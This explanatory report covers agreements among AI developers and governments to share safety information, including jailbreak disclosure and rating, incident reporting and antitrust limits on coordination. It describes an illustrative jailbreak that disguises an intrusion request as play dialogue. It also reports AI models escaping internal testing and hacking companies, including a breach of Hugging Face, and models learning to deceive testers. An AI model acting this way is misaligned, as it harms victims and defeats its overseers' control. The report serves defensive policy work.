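# International agreements to share AI safety information, and protocols for AI systems that interact across organisations

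## What safety information needs to move between organisations, and why is an agreement needed?

International agreements on AI safety information commit governments, AI companies or both to telling each other about dangerous abilities of AI models, security flaws and serious incidents, and in some cases to testing models together. Protocols for interacting AI systems are technical standards and rules of conduct for systems that belong to different organisations and deal directly with one another. The two subjects are related because both concern knowledge that one organisation has and another needs to prevent or stop harm.

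Much of that knowledge starts out in a handful of companies. Developers are organisations, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer's staff are usually the first to learn that a new model has a capability of concern, which is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several governments have also set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute.

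An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools on behalf of a person or organisation, which is its principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as working in a loop. A language model plans a step, such as sending an email or placing an order. The software around the model carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which plans again. An agent can therefore do damage in someone else's systems before any person has read what it wrote.

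### Sharing, reporting and responding

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, generally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

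A hypothetical example illustrates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a developer sells an assistant that manages hospital appointments. During a trial, the assistant deletes some bookings that it cannot reconcile, but a backup restores them within a minute and no patient notices. If the developer tells other companies that build similar assistants what happened, it is sharing information. Months later, the assistant wipes the calendar of a hospital that uses it, and patients miss treatment. If the law counts this as a reportable event, the developer must notify the regulator, which is incident reporting. Meanwhile, its engineers cut off the assistant's access, go back to an earlier version and help the hospital rebuild the calendar, which is incident response.

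| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Two-way or among many parties |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
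| Main actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Forum's brief says only that the direction of incident response depends on context. The Forum's slides of the same title (2026), prepared for a workshop two days later, describe it as two-way or multi-way. That fits the hospital case, where the engineers need the hospital's account of what vanished and the hospital needs to know when it can safely switch the assistant back on.

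Receiving reports does not give a regulator the ability to act on them, and the Forum warns legislators against assuming that it does. Whoever runs the model controls most of the steps that can stop an AI incident. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, lists several of these steps. A provider may have to isolate the servers that run a model, revoke customers' access, freeze further training, restrict what agents can do, or return to a version it knows to be safe. Before an incident starts, someone needs to have the authority to order such disruptive steps.

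Precursors are near misses and warning signs that fall short of the reporting threshold, like the bookings that the backup restored. The Forum holds that these fit voluntary information sharing better than compulsory reporting, mainly because thresholds for them are hard to set. A legal duty works only if different companies apply it in the same way, which requires a definition tied to concrete harms. Precursors are difficult to define that way. Many are anomalies that turn out to mean nothing, and an authority that demanded reports of all of them would have trouble finding the serious ones. Companies will also say less in a sharing forum if discussing a near miss there can trigger a legal duty to report. And a one-way report to a regulator does not reach engineers with a similar product, who can learn the most from a near miss.

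The argument is sound but incomplete. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in a short list of reportable events. Voluntary sharing also lets whoever holds the information decide which warning signs to mention, and the most embarrassing ones may be the most informative. Gekker and colleagues instead propose a standard framework that covers both incidents and near misses, with rules on protection and on when to escalate. There are also no settled definitions of the events to be reported. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to one. A chatbot that breaks its developer's rules in front of one unharmed customer has produced an incident under that definition, but a precursor under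 a reporting law with a high harm threshold.

### Four routes

Safety information can travel from developer to developer, between developers and governments, from government to government, and from agent to agent.

Developers mainly share information about flaws, attack methods and early findings about what models can do. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange this information. A developer's rivals are often best placed to use it, because they run similar models and employ people who can act on a technical description the same day.

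Developers send incident reports to governments, and the Forum also describes voluntary briefings, in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or the early results of its own tests. Governments need to share information with developers as well. Gekker and colleagues point out that AI companies face attacks by foreign states yet have limited access to the classified intelligence that governments hold about those attackers. Agencies cannot simply forward this intelligence, because they must protect the sources and methods behind it.

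Governments need their own way to share safety information because a model that a company trains in one country may be on sale in a hundred others within hours. The company can warn its customers abroad, but it cannot conduct foreign relations. Gekker and colleagues conclude that any durable international approach to standards, verification or incident response will probably require governments to deal directly with one another. One way to do this would be an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government alerts another to a serious AI incident. Safety institutes can also use direct contact between governments to share less urgent information, such as test methods and results.

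AI agents need to exchange a different kind of safety information. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each needs information on whom the other represents, what it is authorised to agree to, and whether that authority is still valid. Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation may withdraw a permission without the update reaching its agent in time, so the agent closes a deal the organisation no longer wants. The counterparty may then ship goods, relying on that deal. The safety information in this case is a short machine-readable message, which is useful only if it arrives before the next action.

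Several organisations may need to know about a single discovery, and each needs different information. If a developer finds that its model can plan an attack on a type of power-grid controller, its rivals should test their own models, its government should warn the grid operators, and other governments whose grids use the same controller would want to know too. The rivals need the prompts that brought out the ability, while the grid operators need to know which controller is at risk and how to protect it, not the prompts.

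### Why useful information stays put

Organisations do not share this information automatically. For example, suppose testers at developer A discover that their model will explain how to break into a water company's control system if they phrase the request as dialogue for a play. Developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, so the same trick may well work on the models of rivals B and C. A repairs its own model within a week, and then has to decide whether to tell B and C.

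If A told B and C, it would protect people who might suffer from an attack planned with B's or C's model. But A would bear all the disadvantages. Its message is a written admission that its product gave dangerous help, and a court or a journalist may one day read it. The message also reveals something about how A tests its models, and gives B a finding that took A's staff weeks, with nothing in return. If A keeps quiet, its own model is secure and hardly anyone will learn that it could have warned the others. B and C are in the same position with their own findings, so each company does best when the others disclose and it does not.

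*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, finds a free-rider problem among self-interested developers. Competitors who wanted to coordinate would also have to build trust, make credible commitments, comply with antitrust law and overcome differences in worldview. The study argues that developers would collectively benefit from avoiding an AI counterpart of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because the public would lose trust in the whole industry. But since the whole industry would share that benefit, any one company has only a weak reason to bear the cost of prevention alone.

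The limited evidence available fits this account. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. They found little sign that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. An outside researcher who finds a flaw that affects many systems must therefore notify each company separately, on forms that require different information. Alerting a coordinating body as well can take much longer. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form of MITRE, an organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws, has 53. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for firms that sell AI security services, likewise report that failures or attacks one organisation discovers often stay unknown to others until they recur. A survey of reporting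 forms cannot detect confidential exchanges, however. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum states that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) under their agreement. The update gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what the members know has been shared.

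An agreement can make A more willing to disclose. It can make access depend on contribution, so that a company that never discloses anything loses access to the others' findings. It can restrict recipients to using a disclosure for safety work, which addresses the worry that B will use A's finding in a sales pitch. A government that joins the agreement or passes supporting law can also provide a safe harbour, a promise that the authorities will not use a good-faith disclosure against the organisation that made it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without such protection organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would improve everyone's awareness of risk.

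An agreement also needs to settle who should receive which information, because a precise description of an unrepaired flaw can be used to exploit it. Many of the same workshop participants favoured tiers, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters reserved for trusted technical bodies. Somebody has to define those tiers and decide who belongs in each, preferably before there is anything urgent to send. Speed matters more here than in most industries. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as models change. If lawyers for two rivals had to negotiate new terms for every disclosure, much of the information would be out of date by the time it arrived.

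Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that partly gets around the developers' reluctance. The finder of a flaw can use it to send one standard report to many developers and coordinating bodies at once, without relying on the first recipient to pass it on. The form helps with flaws that outsiders find, but not with discoveries that developers make in their own unreleased models, which include the earliest signs of worrying new capabilities. An agreement gets those discoveries shared only if members comply, and a member that withholds something is hard to catch.

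### When two organisations' systems cause harm together

In the cases so far, the organisation holding the information knew it was worth sharing. When agents from different organisations interact, it may not know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent's activity log as a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, ideally kept separately for each component so that investigators can see which one contributed to an incident. An interaction between two organisations' agents produces two such logs, one at each organisation. Reid and colleagues call it a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join these records to reconstruct what happened.

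*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that misconfigures a price-monitoring agent, which then floods another firm's service with requests. That firm can see the traffic but not whose agent is sending it. The vendor of the agent's language model has logs linking every call to an account, but it cannot see what the agent does with the model's output, so the logs may look normal. The company that deployed the agent has a record of the instructions and tools it gave the agent, but may not know that there is a problem.

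In July 2026 this happened on a larger scale, when an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the agent's movements through the company's systems but could not identify the model behind it. Days later, OpenAI identified the model as its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

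Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods (platform records, payment trails, court orders) can solve individual cases. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, they argue, and agents can generate incidents much faster than investigators can work through them. Some harms also have no single culprit to trace. Reid and colleagues describe a monitoring gap in which no organisation sees the pattern that all the agents produce together, although each sees its own agents clearly.

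Organisations are also reluctant to share activity logs, which may contain customers' personal data and evidence of the organisation's own mistakes. Sharing a log can harm its owner, while the other side gains an explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation requires. But an organisation has no reason to extend the period if it hasn't heard that its agent was involved in an incident. If it deletes its logs after 30 days and the other side complains on day 40, its half of the record is already gone.

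## What do developers agree to tell each other?

The main working example of developers sharing safety information is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members announced in March 2025. The Forum's mandate had included building a channel for this since its launch in July 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent the year before the announcement working with the members' experts and lawyers to determine what competitors could share, and setting up legal protections. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director described the agreement to a US congressional subcommittee as a voluntary side agreement that all the members had joined.

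The Forum describes sharing as voluntary. A member that shares a finding has some protection, but nothing in the Forum's account suggests that it must share anything. The developers have agreed on which subjects they may discuss and on what a recipient may do with the information.

### Categories and permitted uses

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, so a member might name a hacking group or describe how it gets into a server. Under capabilities of concern, the Forum lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive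 cyberattacks, and model autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue long tasks without supervision.

The Forum kept this list short on purpose. Its brief of May 2026 argues that focusing on a few well-defined risks brings together the teams who build the defences. With a vaguer mandate, those teams would receive a lot of material of little use to them, and an important finding might reach nobody because no one had the job of receiving it.

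A recipient may use what it learns in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in the same brief.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems, profile attackers and compile signs of intrusion |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-specific training practices, for example by generating synthetic data to close a known gap |
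| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack the model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and help others to evaluate models independently |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
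| Monitoring and detection | Look for anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair gaps in its own systems |

The uses overlap, and nearly all of them must be for safety or security. That clearly rules out using a rival's disclosure in a sales pitch, but other cases are harder. Suppose developer A tells developer B that an unusual style of prompt gets much better attack code out of A's model. B needs to know this to test its own model properly. But B's engineers have also learned something about getting better code out of a model, which they could use if they return to product work.

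The Forum describes the legal and technical arrangements only in outline. They provide for secure, confidential exchange, protect intellectual property and are meant to keep members within competition law. The agreement does not appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list of its output up to September 2026. The Forum has not explained how long confidentiality lasts, who owns an improvement that one member makes using another's finding, whether a member can choose who receives what it shares, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Some legal uncertainty evidently remains, since Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to a government agency might become public.

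### Following one jailbreak

In Section 1's jailbreak, a request phrased as dialogue for a play gets A's model to explain how to break into a water company's control system. This example can show how the agreement might work in practice, but several of the steps are inference because the Forum has not published a case that runs from discovery to repair.

A's own testers or an outside researcher may find the trick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements that do not clearly allow them to warn another developer. In those cases the Forum's channel may be the only way for the finding to reach B. But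 Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model lets anyone submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement and report it to other affected developers too.

A then has to judge how serious the jailbreak is. Developers had no common scale for this until 2026, which became a problem when the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 shut down, days after its launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four counts:

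- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

They add up the scores to get a severity level from 0 to 4. They can raise that level at their discretion but cannot lower it.

The water company jailbreak would score high on the first count if the model's instructions would speed up even an expert. It would score low for breadth if it worked only on one type of target, and high for ease of use because anyone can write a few lines of dialogue. It would score low for how easily attackers could find it while A kept the trick secret, but would get the maximum score if somebody posted it online. Severity can also fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious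 software flaw. It would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

The Forum released its own version in November 2026, with four very similar categories. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) likened it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* carries endorsements from all six Forum members except Meta. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. It has not said that any particular rating obliges or even encourages a member to share. It is reasonable to guess that A would use the rating to decide what to send.

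The next step is to send the jailbreak to the other members. Somebody presumably checks first that it fits one of the three categories, but the Forum has not said who. The Forum has confirmed that members exchange collections of jailbreaks. In the two examples it gave when it announced the agreement, it arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's published reports on how attackers were using its models. The companies had already chosen to make this material public, so it was much easier to share than a failure nobody else knows about. It is unclear whether A's item would go to all five other members, and whether they would learn that it came from A.

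B's testers would then try the trick on B's own model. If it worked, they could generate hundreds of variations on the play, train a filter to block them, and attack the model again to see whether the filter holds. All of this falls within the permitted uses. It might not take long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this to dispute Google's statement that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. The only public evidence that such repairs happen is a general statement by the Forum that shared information has led to concrete safety and security improvements across its members.

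### The first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that the Forum used shared information to develop resources for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. These include guidance on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing whether models follow it. The Forum planned to say more about these resources later in the year.

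The Forum has published no figures on how long a finding takes to reach other members or how often a recipient changes anything as a result. It has good reason to keep technical details secret, but totals and averages would be of little help to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use the channel. The typical delay and the proportion of warnings that led to a fix would be more informative than the number of warnings, because a company could share a thousand trivial jailbreaks and withhold a serious one.

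Tests by outsiders partly show how far the members' defences have converged. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave that tests models for several developers, attacked four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. xAI is not a member of the Forum, but Google is, so sixteen months of sharing had not brought every member up to the standard of the best. The test cannot show whether Google lacked information or had it and gave the repairs low priority.

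### Sharing to stop copying

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when an outsider asks a company's model a very large number of questions, in breach of its terms of service, and trains a competing model on the answers. A copier that one developer blocks can move on to another, so each developer benefits from knowing what the others have caught.

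People disagree about whether this is safety work or commercial protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) makes the safety argument that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that state-linked hackers could use the copied abilities against the United States, and that criminals of all kinds can use a copied model without safeguards once a developer releases it openly.

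The commercial interest is just as plain. Bloomberg described the targets as Chinese competitors seeking an edge in the AI race. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate's judiciary committee, noted that people largely accept distillation by researchers as legitimate so long as they are not trying to build a commercial competitor, a standard based on competition rather than safety. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues both that copying erodes the economic basis of America's lead in AI and that it may feed advanced capabilities into Chinese military and intelligence systems.

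If a copier had excellent safeguards and no military customers, most of the safety argument against it would disappear, but the commercial argument would be just as strong. The safety argument is strongest for a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that anyone can download. Such models exist. For *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and low-skill attackers got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time in every domain. That result doesn't show where the model's abilities came from.

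Copying fits the agreement's "threats" category if querying a model in breach of its terms counts as unauthorised access. The permitted uses include detecting unauthorised access, but only for safety and security purposes, so the dispute over motive also affects whether the agreement allows this sharing. Meserole said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the members' lawyers are also unsure whether it is allowed.

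The episode is also only weak evidence that the channel works for more awkward information. A developer has less reason to report a jailbreak in its own model than to report a copier, because reporting the jailbreak means admitting a fault in its product and doesn't offer the chance to slow down a competitor.

### Lessons from cybersecurity

Other industries have exchanged warnings about attacks for decades through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership organisations that each serve one sector, such as banking, electricity or health care. In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and the financial sector's centre opened the following year. If a bank receives a new kind of fraudulent email, it can send a copy to the centre. Analysts there compare it with other reports, remove the bank's name if necessary and tell the other members what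 to block.

Like an ISAC, the Forum's channel is private, confidential and limited to one industry. But ISAC members are mostly victims of the same attackers. A developer that reports a jailbreak is admitting to a defect in something it sells, while a bank that reports a fraudulent email is not. Larger ISACs also have hundreds or thousands of members, which makes it easier to hide who sent a report. The Forum's channel has only six companies, so recipients could often guess the sender.

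The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988, is a closer match for jailbreaks. It takes reports from anyone, works with all the affected vendors on a repair, and publishes an advisory once the repair is out. No vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish statistics on how long repairs took. Under the Forum's agreement, A decides whether B hears about the play trick, but an outsider who found the trick could make sure B heard about it by reporting it to a clearinghouse. Like the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, a clearinghouse would help less with flaws that A's own staff find. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, since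 it is faster to build on existing trust.

Cybersecurity teams also need to tell each other how far a warning may spread. For this they use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses one of these labels for each message:

- **Red** is for the individual recipients only.
- **Amber** allows them to pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need to know. A stricter version, amber+strict, leaves out the clients.
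- **Green** allows them to share it with their wider professional community, but not with the public.
- **Clear** sets no limit.

The labels control who sees a message, while the Forum's nine uses control what a recipient may do with it. A good agreement needs both. A could use amber+strict to send the other members the exact wording of its jailbreak, and green to send developers outside the Forum a general warning about requests disguised as fiction. The Forum has not said whether it uses labels like these. It may hardly need them with six members on equal terms, but they would become much more useful if it admitted companies that its members trusted less.

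### What the agreement leaves out

The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody attacking or manipulating a model. But developers also find models misbehaving when nobody is attacking them. For example, a model may learn during training to deceive its testers or to get round restrictions that block its goal. It is unclear whether the agreement covers such findings.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) helps to show the gap. It sorts worrying behaviour into abuse potential, such as weakness to jailbreaks; dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking; and concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users. The Forum's categories have an obvious place for abuse potential and for dangerous capabilities, but not for propensities. "Model autonomy" is on the Forum's list, but it is an ability, not a tendency. A generous reader could count deception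 as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", and a cautious lawyer could just as easily decide that it falls outside the agreement.

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face as one of several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies. OpenAI could share the hole in its test environment as a vulnerability and the model's hacking skill as a capability of concern. But other developers would most want to know why the model broke out and whether something in its training made that more likely, and such a finding has no clear category. It is also much harder to share than a jailbreak, because explaining it may mean revealing how the company trains its models, which is among its most valuable secrets. The permitted uses would be less of an obstacle, since they already include safer model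 development. Adding a category for misaligned behaviour would therefore be a small change to the text, but it would not make companies more willing to discuss their training.

The agreement also leaves out many developers. No Chinese company is a party, and neither is xAI, although xAI's framework draws on practices that the Forum publishes. Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, so improvements at six companies may push some attackers towards another company's model. Membership alone would not solve this. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a publicly available jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged, so DeepSeek did not need a confidential channel to learn about that flaw. Sharing mainly helps developers that would repair a flaw if they knew about it. Members have also used the channel against Chinese companies, which will probably make those companies less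 inclined to join and members less inclined to invite them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It repeated the aim in May and said it was also exploring exchanges with governments. As of 10 September, its list of publications included no announcement of a new participant. The jailbreak rating framework has since given outsiders a common vocabulary, but not access to members' findings.

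The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that these three Forum members hope to launch a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members. A body with similar powers could make sharing a condition of membership, which would require companies to disclose information that the Forum only permits them to disclose.

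## Does competition law let rival developers coordinate on safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree to do, even when they mean well. It leaves developers fairly free to warn each other about security flaws and to agree on common tests. An agreement on minimum safeguards carries more legal risk, and an agreement to delay new models could well be illegal unless a government requires or authorises it.

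### What the law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Executives of companies that make such agreements can go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could offer alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

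Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object" from those that do so only by their effects. Companies can defend either kind, but only by proving four things: the agreement improves production or technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is necessary, and real competition remains. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches Article 101 up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

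American antitrust law has no general exception for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. Companies may argue that their agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who say that a race to release models is unsafe make much the same argument as the engineers did.

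### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

If developer A tells rivals B and C about the jailbreak that disguises a request as dialogue for a play, it takes little legal risk, because the information is technical, each company decides for itself how to respond, and customers get safer products. The risk rises if A's engineers mention that a model due out in March has the same weakness, because that reveals A's release plans to two rivals. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that even one meeting about commercial plans can be enough for a violation. A fixed list of permitted subjects, like the Frontier Model Forum's, reduces this risk.

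Agreeing on a common test is also usually lawful. If A, B and C measure their models' hacking skills in the same way, customers can compare the models, which helps competition. But companies can also use a safety standard to keep rivals out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic pipes out of its electrical code. Some concerns about the fumes from burning plastic were real, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel producer. An AI test that only a very large company could afford to run might similarly shut out small developers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms.

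Suppose that A, B and C agree not to release any model without a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. Some customers, such as biologists, might pay for a model that refuses less often, but none of the three companies can now offer one. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but the companies would need to show that the agreement benefits competition, for example by increasing buyers' trust in the products, and not just that it benefits the public.

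Agreeing on a minimum safety standard can also break competition law if rivals agree not to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by doing so. The Commission treated this as a cartel even though they had not fixed prices. An agreement on AI safeguards should therefore leave every developer free to do more than it requires.

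Enforcing a minimum safety standard adds to the legal risk. Developers have little reason to keep a promise if there is no penalty for breaking it, but if two developers punish a third by persuading cloud companies to stop serving it, a court may see an illegal boycott. FINRA can punish American brokers because it works under a federal statute and the supervision of a government agency. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly want to set up would be more exposed to lawsuits if it punished developers without a similar statute and supervision.

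The riskiest agreement would be to hold back new models for, say, six months. This limits what customers can buy, like an agreement to produce less, and Article 101 expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. Delaying a dangerous model may protect the public, whereas delaying a cleaner car harms it, but after *Professional Engineers* that difference might not make the agreement lawful. A court might still examine the effects of such an unusual agreement before condemning it. A developer is always free to delay its own model, and a rival may follow its example if it decides alone.

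### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both could be right if Altman meant tests and standards and Amodei meant limits on the pace of development.

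On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that they allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other subscribers. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or statements from confidential witnesses. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals' public replies were acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, who said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also do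 not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required complaints like the subscribers' to contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just companies behaving alike. An executive who says that slower progress would be better has not necessarily promised rivals anything. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement slowed improvement of the products they subscribe to and cost them money. But speaking in public does not by itself protect the companies. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to propose a truce in a price war.

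The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the case can go ahead. Even if it fails, the case may make companies more cautious about seeking permission. According to Stan, the complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Lawyers will probably advise other chief executives against raising the question in essays.

### What protection is available

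The waiver Amodei wants is hard to get. The Justice Department and the FTC can say they do not intend to sue, but only a statute can stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The main American options differ in which plaintiffs they protect developers from and what they cover.

| Remedy | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private suits | Agreements it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
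| 2014 statement on cyber threats | In practice, until the agencies change their minds | None | Sharing security flaws |
| Business review letter | In practice, for the plan the company described | None | Sharing flaws, common tests, perhaps minimum safeguards |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason | Courts must use the rule of reason, and damages are single, not triple | Joint research and common tests |
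| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Yes, while in force | Yes, while in force | Sharing security flaws |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, within the agreement's terms | Yes, within the agreement's terms | In principle, all four |
| New statute | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress |

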